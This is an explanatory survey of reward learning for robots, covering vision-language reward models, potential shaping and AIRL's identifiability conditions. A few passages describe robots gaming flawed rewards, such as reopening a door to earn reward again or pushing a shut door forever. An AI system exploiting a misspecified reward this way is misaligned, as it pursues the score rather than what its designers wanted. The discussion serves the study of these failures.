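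Moving away from the goal is not a problem in itself, because the network's cost doesn't have to equal the distance to the goal. Suppose a robot has to lift a plate over a rail before lowering it into a slot, and its distance from the slot at five moments is 10, 14, 8, 3 and 0 cm. If the cost equals the distance, g_fall is 9 as printed and 25 with the sign changed, and g_smooth is 105. If the network instead gives the starting position a cost of 20 and leaves the other costs the same, the cost falls at every step, so g_fall is 0 in both versions and g_smooth drops to 5.

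Tasks that return the robot to an earlier state, such as wiping a table back and forth, are a problem. A memoryless cost has the same value whenever the arm is at the same position and speed, so any fall in between must be matched by a rise. The version of the penalty with +1 always penalises such a loop, while the printed version ignores it if the cost never rises by more than 1 in a step.

The smoothness penalty penalises brief, sharp changes in cost. If the plate bumps the rail for one moment and the costs are 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, g_smooth is 150. The network therefore tends to spread the cost over the moments around the bump, or reduce it. The smoothness penalty still helped in all four settings that Finn and colleagues tested in simulated reaching and peg insertion, and without it the robot failed to get the peg into the hole. The penalty on rising costs helped in three of the four.

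### Teaching the robot a missing feature

The previous section left open what a robot should do when someone pushes it for a reason that is not among its features. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let the robot ask for data about the missing feature:

1. The robot estimates the rationality coefficient β from the push. If no weighting of the known features makes the push look like a good choice, the estimate is low, and the robot concludes that a feature is missing.
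2. The robot asks for *feature traces*. To teach "close to the laptop", the person moves the arm to a position above the laptop and then leads it away, and repeats this in several directions.
3. The program trains a small network φ whose value should fall along each trace.
4. The program adds φ to the list of features with a weight of zero, uses the original push to update the weights, and plans a new path.

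Step 3 uses the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs of states, with φ in place of the return. Each earlier state in a trace should have a higher value than each later one. The program also treats the starting points of different traces as tied with each other, and likewise the end points. The traces averaged 39 states. Ten traces of that length provide 7,410 ordered pairs and 90 ties, whereas a demonstration only shows that the trajectory as a whole was good.

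Bobu and colleagues used a real seven-jointed arm to compare this method with a maximum-entropy reward network trained on expert demonstrations. In each of three tasks, one feature was missing. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested and led to better paths, although the demonstrations contained more states. In a simulator, 12 people then taught three features with ten traces each. Rewards built on their features were still more accurate than those learned from expert demonstrations.

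The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot because its movement feels uncomfortable may not know how to demonstrate "comfort". A low β can also come from a careless push, in which case the robot will ask about a feature that doesn't exist.

The engineer's choice of inputs still matters. The state had 27 dimensions, covering the positions of the joints and objects and the orientation of the gripper. When the network received both positions and orientations, it learned accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. The input did not include speed or sound, so the robot could not have learned through this method that its motor was too noisy.

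The follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), applies the idea before the robot starts work. People teach each feature separately and then give demonstrations that show how to combine them.

### Rewards that ignore appearance

A reward computed from images may fail when someone moves the camera or replaces an object. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), Xu, Sun and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing appearance from the input. Their program finds the gripper, the object and the target in the first image, tracks points on them in three dimensions, and expresses the points' positions relative to the objects.

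A short program then turns these positions into a progress score. A language model writes the program, and a numerical search sets its thresholds and weights using five successful demonstrations. A good program recognises the stages of the task and gives scores that rise over time. The robot earns a reward when its progress increases, and also records the highest milestone it has reached.

In simulation, Xu and colleagues tested how well the scores ranked successful, partly successful and random runs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the true ranking, their method reached 0.80 under the original conditions, compared with 0.53 for the best image-based alternative. With different objects, the difference was smaller, at 0.53 compared with 0.45.

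They also reused the reward for opening a box with a real arm. The robot spent 30 minutes learning a new policy under each changed condition.

| Change | Successes with the image-based reward | Successes with the tracked-point reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
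| First new box | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Second new box | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

When the researchers replaced the program with a transformer that received the same points, the correlation between scores and elapsed time in successful runs rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the score for ranking good and bad runs fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A network trained only on successful runs can learn to track elapsed time. After the objects moved, the ranking scores were closer, at 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the transformer, so the program's advantage may be small under the conditions it was meant for. Removing the object-centred coordinates lowered the score more, to 0.47.

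Tracked points leave out appearance, which is right for a task like opening boxes. But they would not show when toast is dark enough to stop toasting, or whether a table is clean.

### What to do when reward networks disagree

An *ensemble* is a set of reward networks trained on the same task, such as the three that Christiano and colleagues trained on different samples of the comparisons. The networks tend to agree where the data determines the reward and may differ elsewhere. In the earlier detour example, suppose three networks score the tiles at −0.9, −1 and −1.2 and agree on everything else. The detour then returns 6.39, 6.20 or 5.82, compared with 6 for the rug, so the rug has the higher return only under the third network.

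A robot that averages the three estimates takes the detour, which has a mean of 6.14. A cautious robot compares the worst cases and takes the rug. If someone is nearby, the robot can ask them to compare the two routes, as Christiano and colleagues' program did with clips. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could similarly ask for new feature traces that start where an ensemble's predictions differ.

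Training thousands of full networks would be too slow, but a program can keep most of one network fixed and vary only its last layer. If Φ(τ) is the sum of the fixed features along a trajectory, the return is w·Φ(τ), and Bayes' rule gives a distribution over the weights w:

P(w | comparisons) ∝ P(w) × Π 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·[Φ(preferred) − Φ(other)]))

where Π multiplies over all the comparisons. The program computes each Φ once, so testing another w takes only a few multiplications. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports drawing tens of thousands of reward functions in minutes on a laptop. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) drew 200,000 for each of five Atari games, and the resulting policies beat those of T-REX, which learns a single reward, in three of them.

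An engineer can also use the samples to check a policy before anyone uses it. The program calculates the policy's return under every sampled reward and finds, for example, the value that 95% of these returns exceed. If that value is too low, the engineer can reject the policy or collect more comparisons.

This check covers only uncertainty about the last layer. If people prefer a corridor for its lighting and the fixed features describe only its floor, all 200,000 rewards will be wrong in the same way. *Inverse Preference Learning* tested the last-layer method with random combinations of the inputs as features. The method scored 96.6 on one lifting task but 10.3 on a walking task where the retuned full network scored 68.8. Members of an ensemble can also share an error, because they usually have the same inputs and similar data.

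If an ensemble's prediction differs from a person's label, the label may be wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested a filter that leaves out comparisons when the predictions of three memoryless networks strongly contradict the recorded label. It raised the average locomotion score from 61 to 67 but made no difference on robot-arm tasks, where they suspect it removed comparisons between similarly good behaviours rather than mislabelled ones. When they reversed an extra 30% of the locomotion labels, the memoryless networks with the filter scored 59.8, overtaking a transformer without it at 57.0.

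## Vision-language reward models trained across many robots

The reward networks described so far each serve one task or a few similar ones, so a new task requires new demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. Many researchers now train one large model for many tasks and robots instead. It receives a video of a robot and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the desk", and returns a score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, reviewed 114 methods that use large pretrained models to judge robot behaviour. The usual pipeline has four steps:

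1. The engineer starts with a *vision-language model*, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Its earlier training on huge collections of images and text lets it recognise cups and desks.
2. The engineer collects videos of robots, and sometimes of people, with an instruction for each. Labels record how far each run has progressed, whether it succeeded, or which of two runs was better.
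3. *Fine-tuning* continues the network's training on these labels, often changing only some of its weights.
4. A robot practises a new task by reinforcement learning, with the model's score as its reward.

These models infer a goal from human data only in a limited sense. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that explain behaviour, because they score progress directly. The instruction states the task, and the demonstrations show what carrying it out looks like. The methods have no model of how people choose, and so no choice set or rationality coefficient. Most instead assume that a successful video shows steady progress, so that the middle frame shows the task half done.

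The model therefore does not learn preferences that the instruction leaves out. All ten deliveries in the coffee log ended with a cup on the desk, so all would get the maximum score. The model could learn to recognise a delivered cup, but it would not learn that people prefer the tiles to the rug.

### Where the failures come from

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, but a reward model also has to recognise failure. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" and no success at "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote the new instructions, and another check removed examples whose scores didn't fit. The researchers also cut successful videos short to show unfinished tasks,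 and added real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies on tasks they have chosen. The resulting model, RoboReward, gives each run a single score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). It has versions with 4 billion (4B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, wanted to use failed runs that nobody had scored. It is hard to say how much progress a failed run made at each moment, but easy to say that a successful run of the same task was better. Their dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failures. Training uses three kinds of comparison:

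- A successful run is better than a failed or less complete run of the same task.
- A video that matches the instruction is better than a video of another task, which gets zero progress throughout.
- A video played forwards is better than one in which part of the action runs backwards.

Robometer has 4 billion parameters and three outputs. For each frame, it predicts progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which is better. The progress labels for successful runs depend only on time, so frame t of T has the label t/T. During training, every video has the same number of frames, so the network can't use length as a sign of quality.

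In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took frames from 24 sources of robot and human video and treated later frames as closer to success, without collecting or creating failures. They then trained three separate 8B models. One predicts which of two frames is closer to the goal, one estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and one predicts whether the task is finished.

How failure examples are made affects what the model learns. Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that rewound videos teach a model to give lower scores to backward playback, whereas real failures, such as a robot dropping a cup, happen forwards in time. Changing the instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but gives it less practice at noticing when a robot has put the right object in the wrong place.

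### How accurate the scores are

Lee and colleagues compared 22 models on 2,831 runs by 14 types of robot, after people had checked every score. The table gives the average error on the five-point scale for some of the models.

| Model | All runs | RoboArena runs only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
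| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The last-placed model had an error of 1.607. RoboReward 8B started as Qwen3-VL 8B, so comparing the two shows the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced the error by 0.079 on RoboArena, where the failures are real, and by 0.234 on the other runs, where the researchers created the failures by the same method as in the training data. The overall result therefore probably overstates how much fine-tuning helps with real failures. Training still needed the artificial failures, because without them the 4B model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Removing only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075.

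Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories from three institutions. They measured how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Robometer reached 0.64, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. When trained on RoboReward's data instead, Robometer reached 0.55, so both its extra data and its training method seem to help.

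They also measured how closely the scores for successful videos followed elapsed time, which is a common test of progress models.

| Robometer trained on | Correlation with time | Ranking of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, no failed runs | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress labels and comparisons, with failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The first measure hardly changes, while the second doubles. A model's output can track elapsed time almost perfectly even when the model is poor at distinguishing success from failure.

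The accuracy of the Large Reward Models is low. Fine-tuning reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test frames are spread evenly over the eleven progress levels, as in training, a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.273. That constant output would be useless as a reward, but the fine-tuned model may still rank frames usefully. Accuracy at recognising finished tasks barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.4%.

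### Training robots with the scores

In simulated tests by Lee and colleagues, more accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. Learned progress scores worked much better than learned success labels and nearly as well as the true reward. In another simulator, Robometer's rewards let a robot learn two new tasks with a quarter to half of the practice it needed with rewards only for success.

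Both teams then improved existing policies on real arms. The table shows success rates over 20 trials. Lee and colleagues ran the first two tasks with RoboReward 8B, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues ran the other two with RoboReward 4B.

| Task | Before practice | RoboReward | Robometer | Success judged by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | 5% | 50% | not tested | 75% |
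| Opening a drawer | 10% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
| A task with one stage | 20% | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| A task with two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% | not tested |

On the first two tasks, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 raised success only to 10% and 45%. In the one-stage task, RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which also ended the attempt early. Robometer also determined when each attempt or stage was complete, so people only had to put the objects back.

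Wu and colleagues found a smaller effect in simulation. Their progress model raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. Robometer reached 57.4% and RoboReward 53.4%. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so differences this small may be due to chance. Summing the outputs of all three Large Reward Models gave 55.3%, worse than using any one of them.

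On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model to choose which recordings to imitate. The program scored 60 recorded runs per task, repeated the best ones in the training data, cut others off at their highest-scoring point, and discarded the worst. The table shows success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Original policy | Scores from Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning | Scores from the fine-tuned model |
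|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto a cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Opening a drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

The fine-tuned model helped on every task, but the original vision-language model made the policy worse on two. Choosing good recordings may be easier than rewarding a robot's practice, because a robot learning from recordings has no chance to find and exploit the model's errors.

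### Scores that contradict comparisons

The same model may give one run a higher score than another but rank them in the opposite order when it compares them directly. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to label robot videos with both scores and direct comparisons, and found such contradictions in 20.15% of the pairs.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues keep the comparisons and change the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose the comparisons rank four deliveries from worst to best, and their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The second and third scores are the wrong way round, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, and then rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5. No score now reverses a comparison, although the second and third deliveries are tied despite their different ranks. Wang, Zhan and colleagues proved that, before rounding, the corrected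 scores are at least as close to the true ones as the originals were, if the comparisons are right.

A 4B model trained on the corrected data scored 77.96 out of 100 on a test that combines scoring and comparing, compared with 67.83 for RoboReward 4B. The same model trained on uncorrected labels scored 77.09, so most of the gain came from adding comparisons and questions about the videos. Correcting the labels had more effect on consistency, raising agreement between scores and comparisons from 64.8% to 71.9% of test pairs. RoboReward 8B remained slightly better at the original task of scoring a single run, at 77.95 compared with 75.98. The researchers tested the model as a training reward only on generated videos of robots, so its effect on real robot learning is unknown.

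### When progress does not follow the clock

Suppose someone takes ten seconds to carry the coffee, but stops halfway for another ten to answer a question. The label t/T rises from 0.25 to 0.75 while they stand still. Without the pause, that spot would have been labelled 0.5. Everything before the pause also looks further from completion than it was.

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, give this as a reason not to measure progress by time in videos of everyday life, where people hesitate and do several things at once. Their method uses videos that people recorded with head-mounted cameras. A network learns to predict how points on the relevant objects will move next, and the robot earns a reward when the objects move that way:

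reward = Σ max(0, cos(angle between predicted and observed movement))

where the sum runs over the tracked points. A pause in a video now affects the reward only at that moment, and the person's hand can look quite different from the robot's gripper.

Verghese and Atkeson trained one network per task and started each robot policy from 10 demonstrations. After 100 practice attempts, average success rose from 45% to 77% at opening a microwave, from 45% to 73% at folding a cloth, and from 40% to 57% at wiping a counter. With VIP, an earlier reward model trained to estimate how far each frame is from the goal, success fell to 23%, 8% and 22%. When the robot missed the microwave's handle but pulled back anyway, VIP gave some reward, while the new method gave none because the door had not moved. But VIP is a general model, so the comparison also reflects the benefit of training for each task.

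The formula does not penalize movement in the wrong direction, so a robot could in principle open a door, push it shut and earn the reward again by reopening it, like the vacuum robot that dumps its dirt. The network also receives the fraction of the task time that has passed, so the method still depends partly on elapsed time.

*Retries* cause similar problems, even in videos that end in success. Wang, Niu and colleagues released 3,156 successful runs of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Mistakes such as dropped objects and empty grasps occurred in 3% of the expert demonstrations and in 73% of the runs where a person corrected a policy as it acted. The usual metric, which correlates a model's scores with time, penalises a model for correctly lowering its score after a drop, so the researchers compared scores with targets that fall during labelled mistakes. By convention, the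 targets fall at the rate at which progress had been rising, so a three-second mistake lowers the target by the same amount whether the bottle slips a little or falls back into the bin.

Mistakes can also leave it unclear which stage a task has reached. If the bottle may or may not have been scanned, an estimate halfway between the two possible values is wrong either way. Wang, Niu and colleagues' model uses earlier frames and keeps several possible values, then picks from the likely ones the value closest to its last estimate. On the bottle task, choosing this way gave an average error of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 6.0 for taking the median of the possible values.

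Some steps are reversible, so the robot can achieve something and then lose it. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models and model variants on 1,117 real-robot videos, labelled so that progress falls when this happens. None of the models tracked these losses reliably. Robometer detected 26% of all falls in progress, and only 18% of the falls it reported were real. It did better when a robot lost something it had already achieved, detecting more than half of these cases. RoboReward 4B detected only 4% of all falls, partly because its five grades are too coarse to show small changes. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, comparing two frames at a time, performed best overall. It detected 36% of all falls, and 33% of those it reported were real.

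All the models had trouble when a robot put an object in the wrong place, because a careful placement looks like progress unless the model compares it with the instruction. Final scores were more useful than moment-by-moment ones. Among the 10% of runs that Robometer or RoboReward rated highest, complete successes were about twice as common as usual.

For some tasks, how the robot does the job matters as much as the result. RoboReward's grades describe only the final state, so a robot that knocks over a plant on the way could still get a 5 for a full cup on the desk. The final state also may not show whether the robot stirred a pot, because the pot may look the same before and after. Robometer can learn how a task should be done from comparisons, but most of its comparisons are between success and failure, between different tasks, or between forward and backward playback. Liang, Lin and colleagues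 cite a real-robot study by Tian and colleagues in which learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe behaviour that people rejected. Comparisons on named qualities, such as the hygiene labels for serving toast described earlier, address the robot's behaviour during the task more directly.

### New robots, hidden views and long tasks

A reward model's accuracy can vary widely between robots and scenes, which an average doesn't show. RoboReward 8B had the lowest overall error in Lee and colleagues' test, but its error was 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, about twice its average. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.283 on one dataset to 1.366 on another. An engineer with a new robot should therefore test the model on some of that robot's successes and failures before using it as a reward.

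The camera may also miss the part of the scene that shows whether the task succeeded. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that hiding this part made nearly every model less accurate. None of the models, as tested, could indicate that there was too little evidence to judge. When the view showed nothing of the task, most models that compared pairs of frames still indicated progress. Adding cameras helped the models that take each view as a separate input.

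The two-stage result for RoboReward suggests that long tasks are harder. *RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the vision-language model only to decide whether the current step is complete. The rest of the method works like the reward machines in the previous section, except that a language model writes the steps and their rewards. The program also gives the policy the current step as input. The table shows average success on 75 simulated tasks, with every policy trained from scratch.

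| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| RoboStep, steps checked by simulator rules | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, steps checked by a vision-language model | 49.0% |
| Final success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 6.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |

The comparison favours RoboStep, whose step rewards use exact simulator measurements, such as distances, while the other models receive only images. It therefore doesn't show that checking steps is ten times as good as scoring progress. The general models' low scores are still informative, because in the successful real-robot tests the policies could already do the task occasionally, so the reward mainly had to distinguish better attempts from worse ones. A policy that learns from scratch needs useful rewards for behaviour that looks nothing like a demonstration.

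Mistakes in checking steps can make the robot fail, especially accepting an unfinished step. In a test with artificial errors, wrongly accepting 30% of unfinished steps cut success from 94% to 22%, while wrongly rejecting 30% of finished steps cut it to 66%. A rejected step can pass at the next check, whereas the robot moves on before it is ready if the check accepts an unfinished step. The program also has to return to an earlier step when part of the task is undone. After Zhang, Yi and colleagues reversed part of a task, policies recovered in 76% of runs if the vision-language model re-estimated the current step, and in 1.5% if it did not.

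## Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even with the right behaviour model and an unlimited log, an engineer may find that many reward functions fit. The simplest is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour if the behaviour model assumes perfect choice. Boltzmann rationality rules it out for the coffee log, because if every reward were zero, people would take the three routes equally often instead of in a 2–7–1 split. Other ambiguities remain under both models.

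A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out. Usually it is only *partially identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would leave a set of candidates, called the *feasible set*. A large feasible set is harmless if every reward in it leads the robot to the same behaviour, so whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the robot will use the reward for.

### Potential shaping

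In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a way to change a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function Φ, the *potential*, that gives each state a number. Then add the discounted potential of the next state to each step's reward, and subtract the potential of the current state:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the potential Φ of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero where the run ends, only −Φ(start) remains. Every policy's total reward changes by this same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

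Suppose a robot walks from a start through a hall to a desk, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the desk. Let Φ be 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Added by shaping | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Hall to desk | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | −4 |

The original return is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the new one is 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9. The robot also gains nothing by walking back and forth. Going from the hall back to the start scores −5, so the return for a round trip is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, as it was before.

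Taken literally, the new reward describes someone who likes halls and dislikes desks, but no log from this building could rule it out. The optimal advantages from the section on comparisons are another example, because they are the true reward shaped with Φ equal to each state's value.

### When someone shuts the door

Many reward networks take only the state and the action as input. While the hall door is open, "forward" always leads from the start to the hall, so such a network can assign the 4.5 to the action itself. If someone then shuts the door, the robot still earns 4.5 each time it pushes against the door and stays where it is. Pushing forever returns 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45, so the robot has little reason to look for another way to the desk.

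A network that received the next state and had learned the shaping formula exactly would score each push at 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. The robot fails because the network attributes the reward to the action, although that reward depended on the door.

### Splitting the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to deal with this problem. They split f, the function that its discriminator learns, into two parts:

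f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward and h is a potential that can absorb any shaping. Because g takes only the state as input, it cannot reward an action such as a push. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. "Optimal" here refers to the causal-entropy model, in which action probabilities fix the differences between Q-values. They state two theorems:

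- Suppose the true reward depends only on the state and the training dynamics are *decomposable*, a condition explained below. If the learned reward also depends only on the state and gives the same optimal policy in training, it is disentangled for all dynamics. The proof shows that it equals the true reward plus a constant.
- If a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics, it depends only on the state.

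The proof of the converse uses a robot that repeatedly chooses between a room worth +1 and a room worth −1. A network can assign these scores to the two actions instead of the rooms. If someone then swaps the doors, the robot keeps choosing the same action and enters the room worth −1 every time.

This example shows the danger of rewarding actions, but the converse also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and for those it is too strong. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. A reward shaped with the next state is therefore disentangled even though it is not a function of the state alone.

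Another theorem applies to AIRL itself. If, in addition, every action has only one possible outcome and training finds the best possible f, then g equals the true reward plus a constant and h equals the value function plus a constant.

The dynamics are decomposable if all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. In the start, hall and desk example, with no waiting or turning back, each state leads to only one other, so no two states are linked. The network can therefore assign a reward of 4.5 to the start and −4 to the hall, even though its only input is the state. When the door shuts, the robot stays at the start and collects 4.5 per step.

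If people could also wait anywhere, they could stay at the start or move to the hall, and stay in the hall or move to the desk. These choices would link all three places. A score of 4.5 for the start would then predict that people linger there, which would not match the log.

The leftover constant is harmless only if runs never end or all have the same length. Suppose the run ends at the desk and the learned reward is 1 too high everywhere. Going straight to the desk then returns 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, while waiting forever at the start returns 10.

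### Transfer tests

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions that gave a reward only for acting in one state. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. When g also received the action, AIRL learned a shaped version of it. After the researchers changed the dynamics, a policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while one trained on the shaped reward did only slightly better than random behaviour.

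In the next test, a point had to get round a wall in a maze to reach a goal. The way round was on the left in training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The version that received actions had learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked.

Finally, they trained rewards on a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and then they shrank and disabled its two front legs. The table shows average scores over five runs.

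| What the disabled ant used | Score |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy, whole-trajectory discriminator, state only | −43.4 |
| New policy, whole-trajectory discriminator, state and action | −44.8 |
| Old policy, trained with GAIL on the healthy ant | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the disabled ant learned to turn towards its direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs, although the healthy ant had run sideways. The reward transferred, but the policy reached only 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. In the maze and ant tests, g was a linear function and only h was a neural network, so the results don't show whether a more flexible reward would transfer as well.

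Restricting g to the state also prevents the reward from penalising effort. On a simulated running task without transfer, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that received actions and 1,811 for the expert.

### The dispute over AIRL's conditions

Other researchers later found that AIRL transferred poorly, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a counterexample with three states. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability one third, and the outer two lead only to themselves. All three states are linked, but Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward. They propose a different condition:

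rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

Here P is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix, and |S| is the number of states. The *rank* is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. It is 1 in the counterexample, but the condition requires 2.

P averages over actions, so it omits information that determines whether the counterexample works. If the middle state offers three actions that each lead to a definite state, choices there provide evidence about the reward, and Fu and colleagues' proof holds. If every action instead leads to a random state, choices there provide no evidence, and the theorem fails even though the dynamics are decomposable. P is the same in both cases, so no condition on P alone can distinguish them.

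The rank condition can also hold when the reward cannot be recovered. For example, a robot might have only one action, which moves it back and forth between two rooms. The rank is 1, as required, but the robot never has a choice, so its behaviour fits every reward.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call decomposability overly restrictive and argue that the rank condition almost always holds in large environments. They fill P with random probabilities and prove that, as the number of states grows, P − I has exactly one singular value of zero while the rest approach 1. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states gave the same result. But a robot on a floor plan can reach only neighbouring cells in one step, so nearly every entry of P is zero. The proof allows for some known obstacles but does not cover a P with so many zeros.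 Even where the proof applies, it does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered, because the rank condition does not guarantee this.

The experiments in these two papers are better evidence for AIRL. Both use *PPO*, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns only from the current policy's runs, to infer the reward. They then train the new policy with *SAC*, which reuses old runs and adds a bonus for entropy. In three tests with changed mazes and two with changed ants, the resulting policies performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, but rewards inferred with SAC transferred badly.

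Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to SAC's entropy bonus, which in their derivation makes the reward depend partly on the training policy. This dependence arises because they assume an expert who ignores entropy, and it would vanish for the causal-entropy expert that Fu and colleagues assume. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou instead attribute the difference to instability from reusing old runs. SAC has an entropy bonus and also reuses old runs, so the tests cannot separate the two explanations. A third algorithm, TD3, reuses old runs without an entropy bonus and might have settled the question, but it failed to train properly inside AIRL.

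### Which differences are harmless

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and classify the ways two such rewards can differ. These include shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and *redistribution over next states*, which changes the rewards of individual outcomes but leaves the average reward for each action unchanged.

In the earlier wet-floor example, one in ten crossings ends in a fall, so scores of −20 for a fall and 0 for a safe crossing average −2. Scores of +16 for a fall and −4 for a safe crossing have the same average and fit people's choices equally well. If the floor gets wetter and half of all crossings end in a fall, the average becomes −10 under the first reward and +6 under the second, so a robot with the second reward would seek out the wet floor.

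| Difference between two rewards | Same environment | New dynamics | New discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive multiple | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Shaping, with the next state as an input | Harmless | Harmless | Can change the best policy |
| Redistribution over next states | Harmless | Can change the best policy | Harmless |
| Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Keeps the best policies, but can reorder the others | Can change the best policy | Can change the best policy |

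"Harmless" means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that two rewards give the same ranking in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of the changes in the first three rows.

They also worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each behaviour model. If people follow the Boltzmann model with a known β, or the causal-entropy model, unlimited data determine the reward except for shaping and redistribution. Any reward that fits the data can then be used to compare any two policies, even mediocre ones, in the environment where people gave the data.

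Optimal people provide less information than noisy ones. If someone always takes the tiles, the robot can infer that the tiles are best, but not whether the rug is better than the gap. A noisy person occasionally crosses the rug or goes through the gap, and the robot can use those choices to compare the two. The robot learns even less if an optimal person has several equally good routes and always uses the same one, because it cannot tell whether the unused routes are as good or worse.

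A shaped reward can make a robot prefer the wrong behaviour if the robot's discount differs from the one used for shaping. In the start, hall and desk example, waiting in the hall scores 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step under the shaped reward. With a discount of 0.8, a robot gets 4.5 − 0.8 × 4 = 1.3 for delivering the coffee, but 2.5 for walking to the hall and waiting there for ever. Under the true reward, it would get 0.8 for delivering the coffee and nothing for waiting.

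Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1. They prove that if the dynamics differ even slightly from those in training, the feasible set contains two rewards that are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment. The same holds for any change in the discount, as long as actions affect what happens next.

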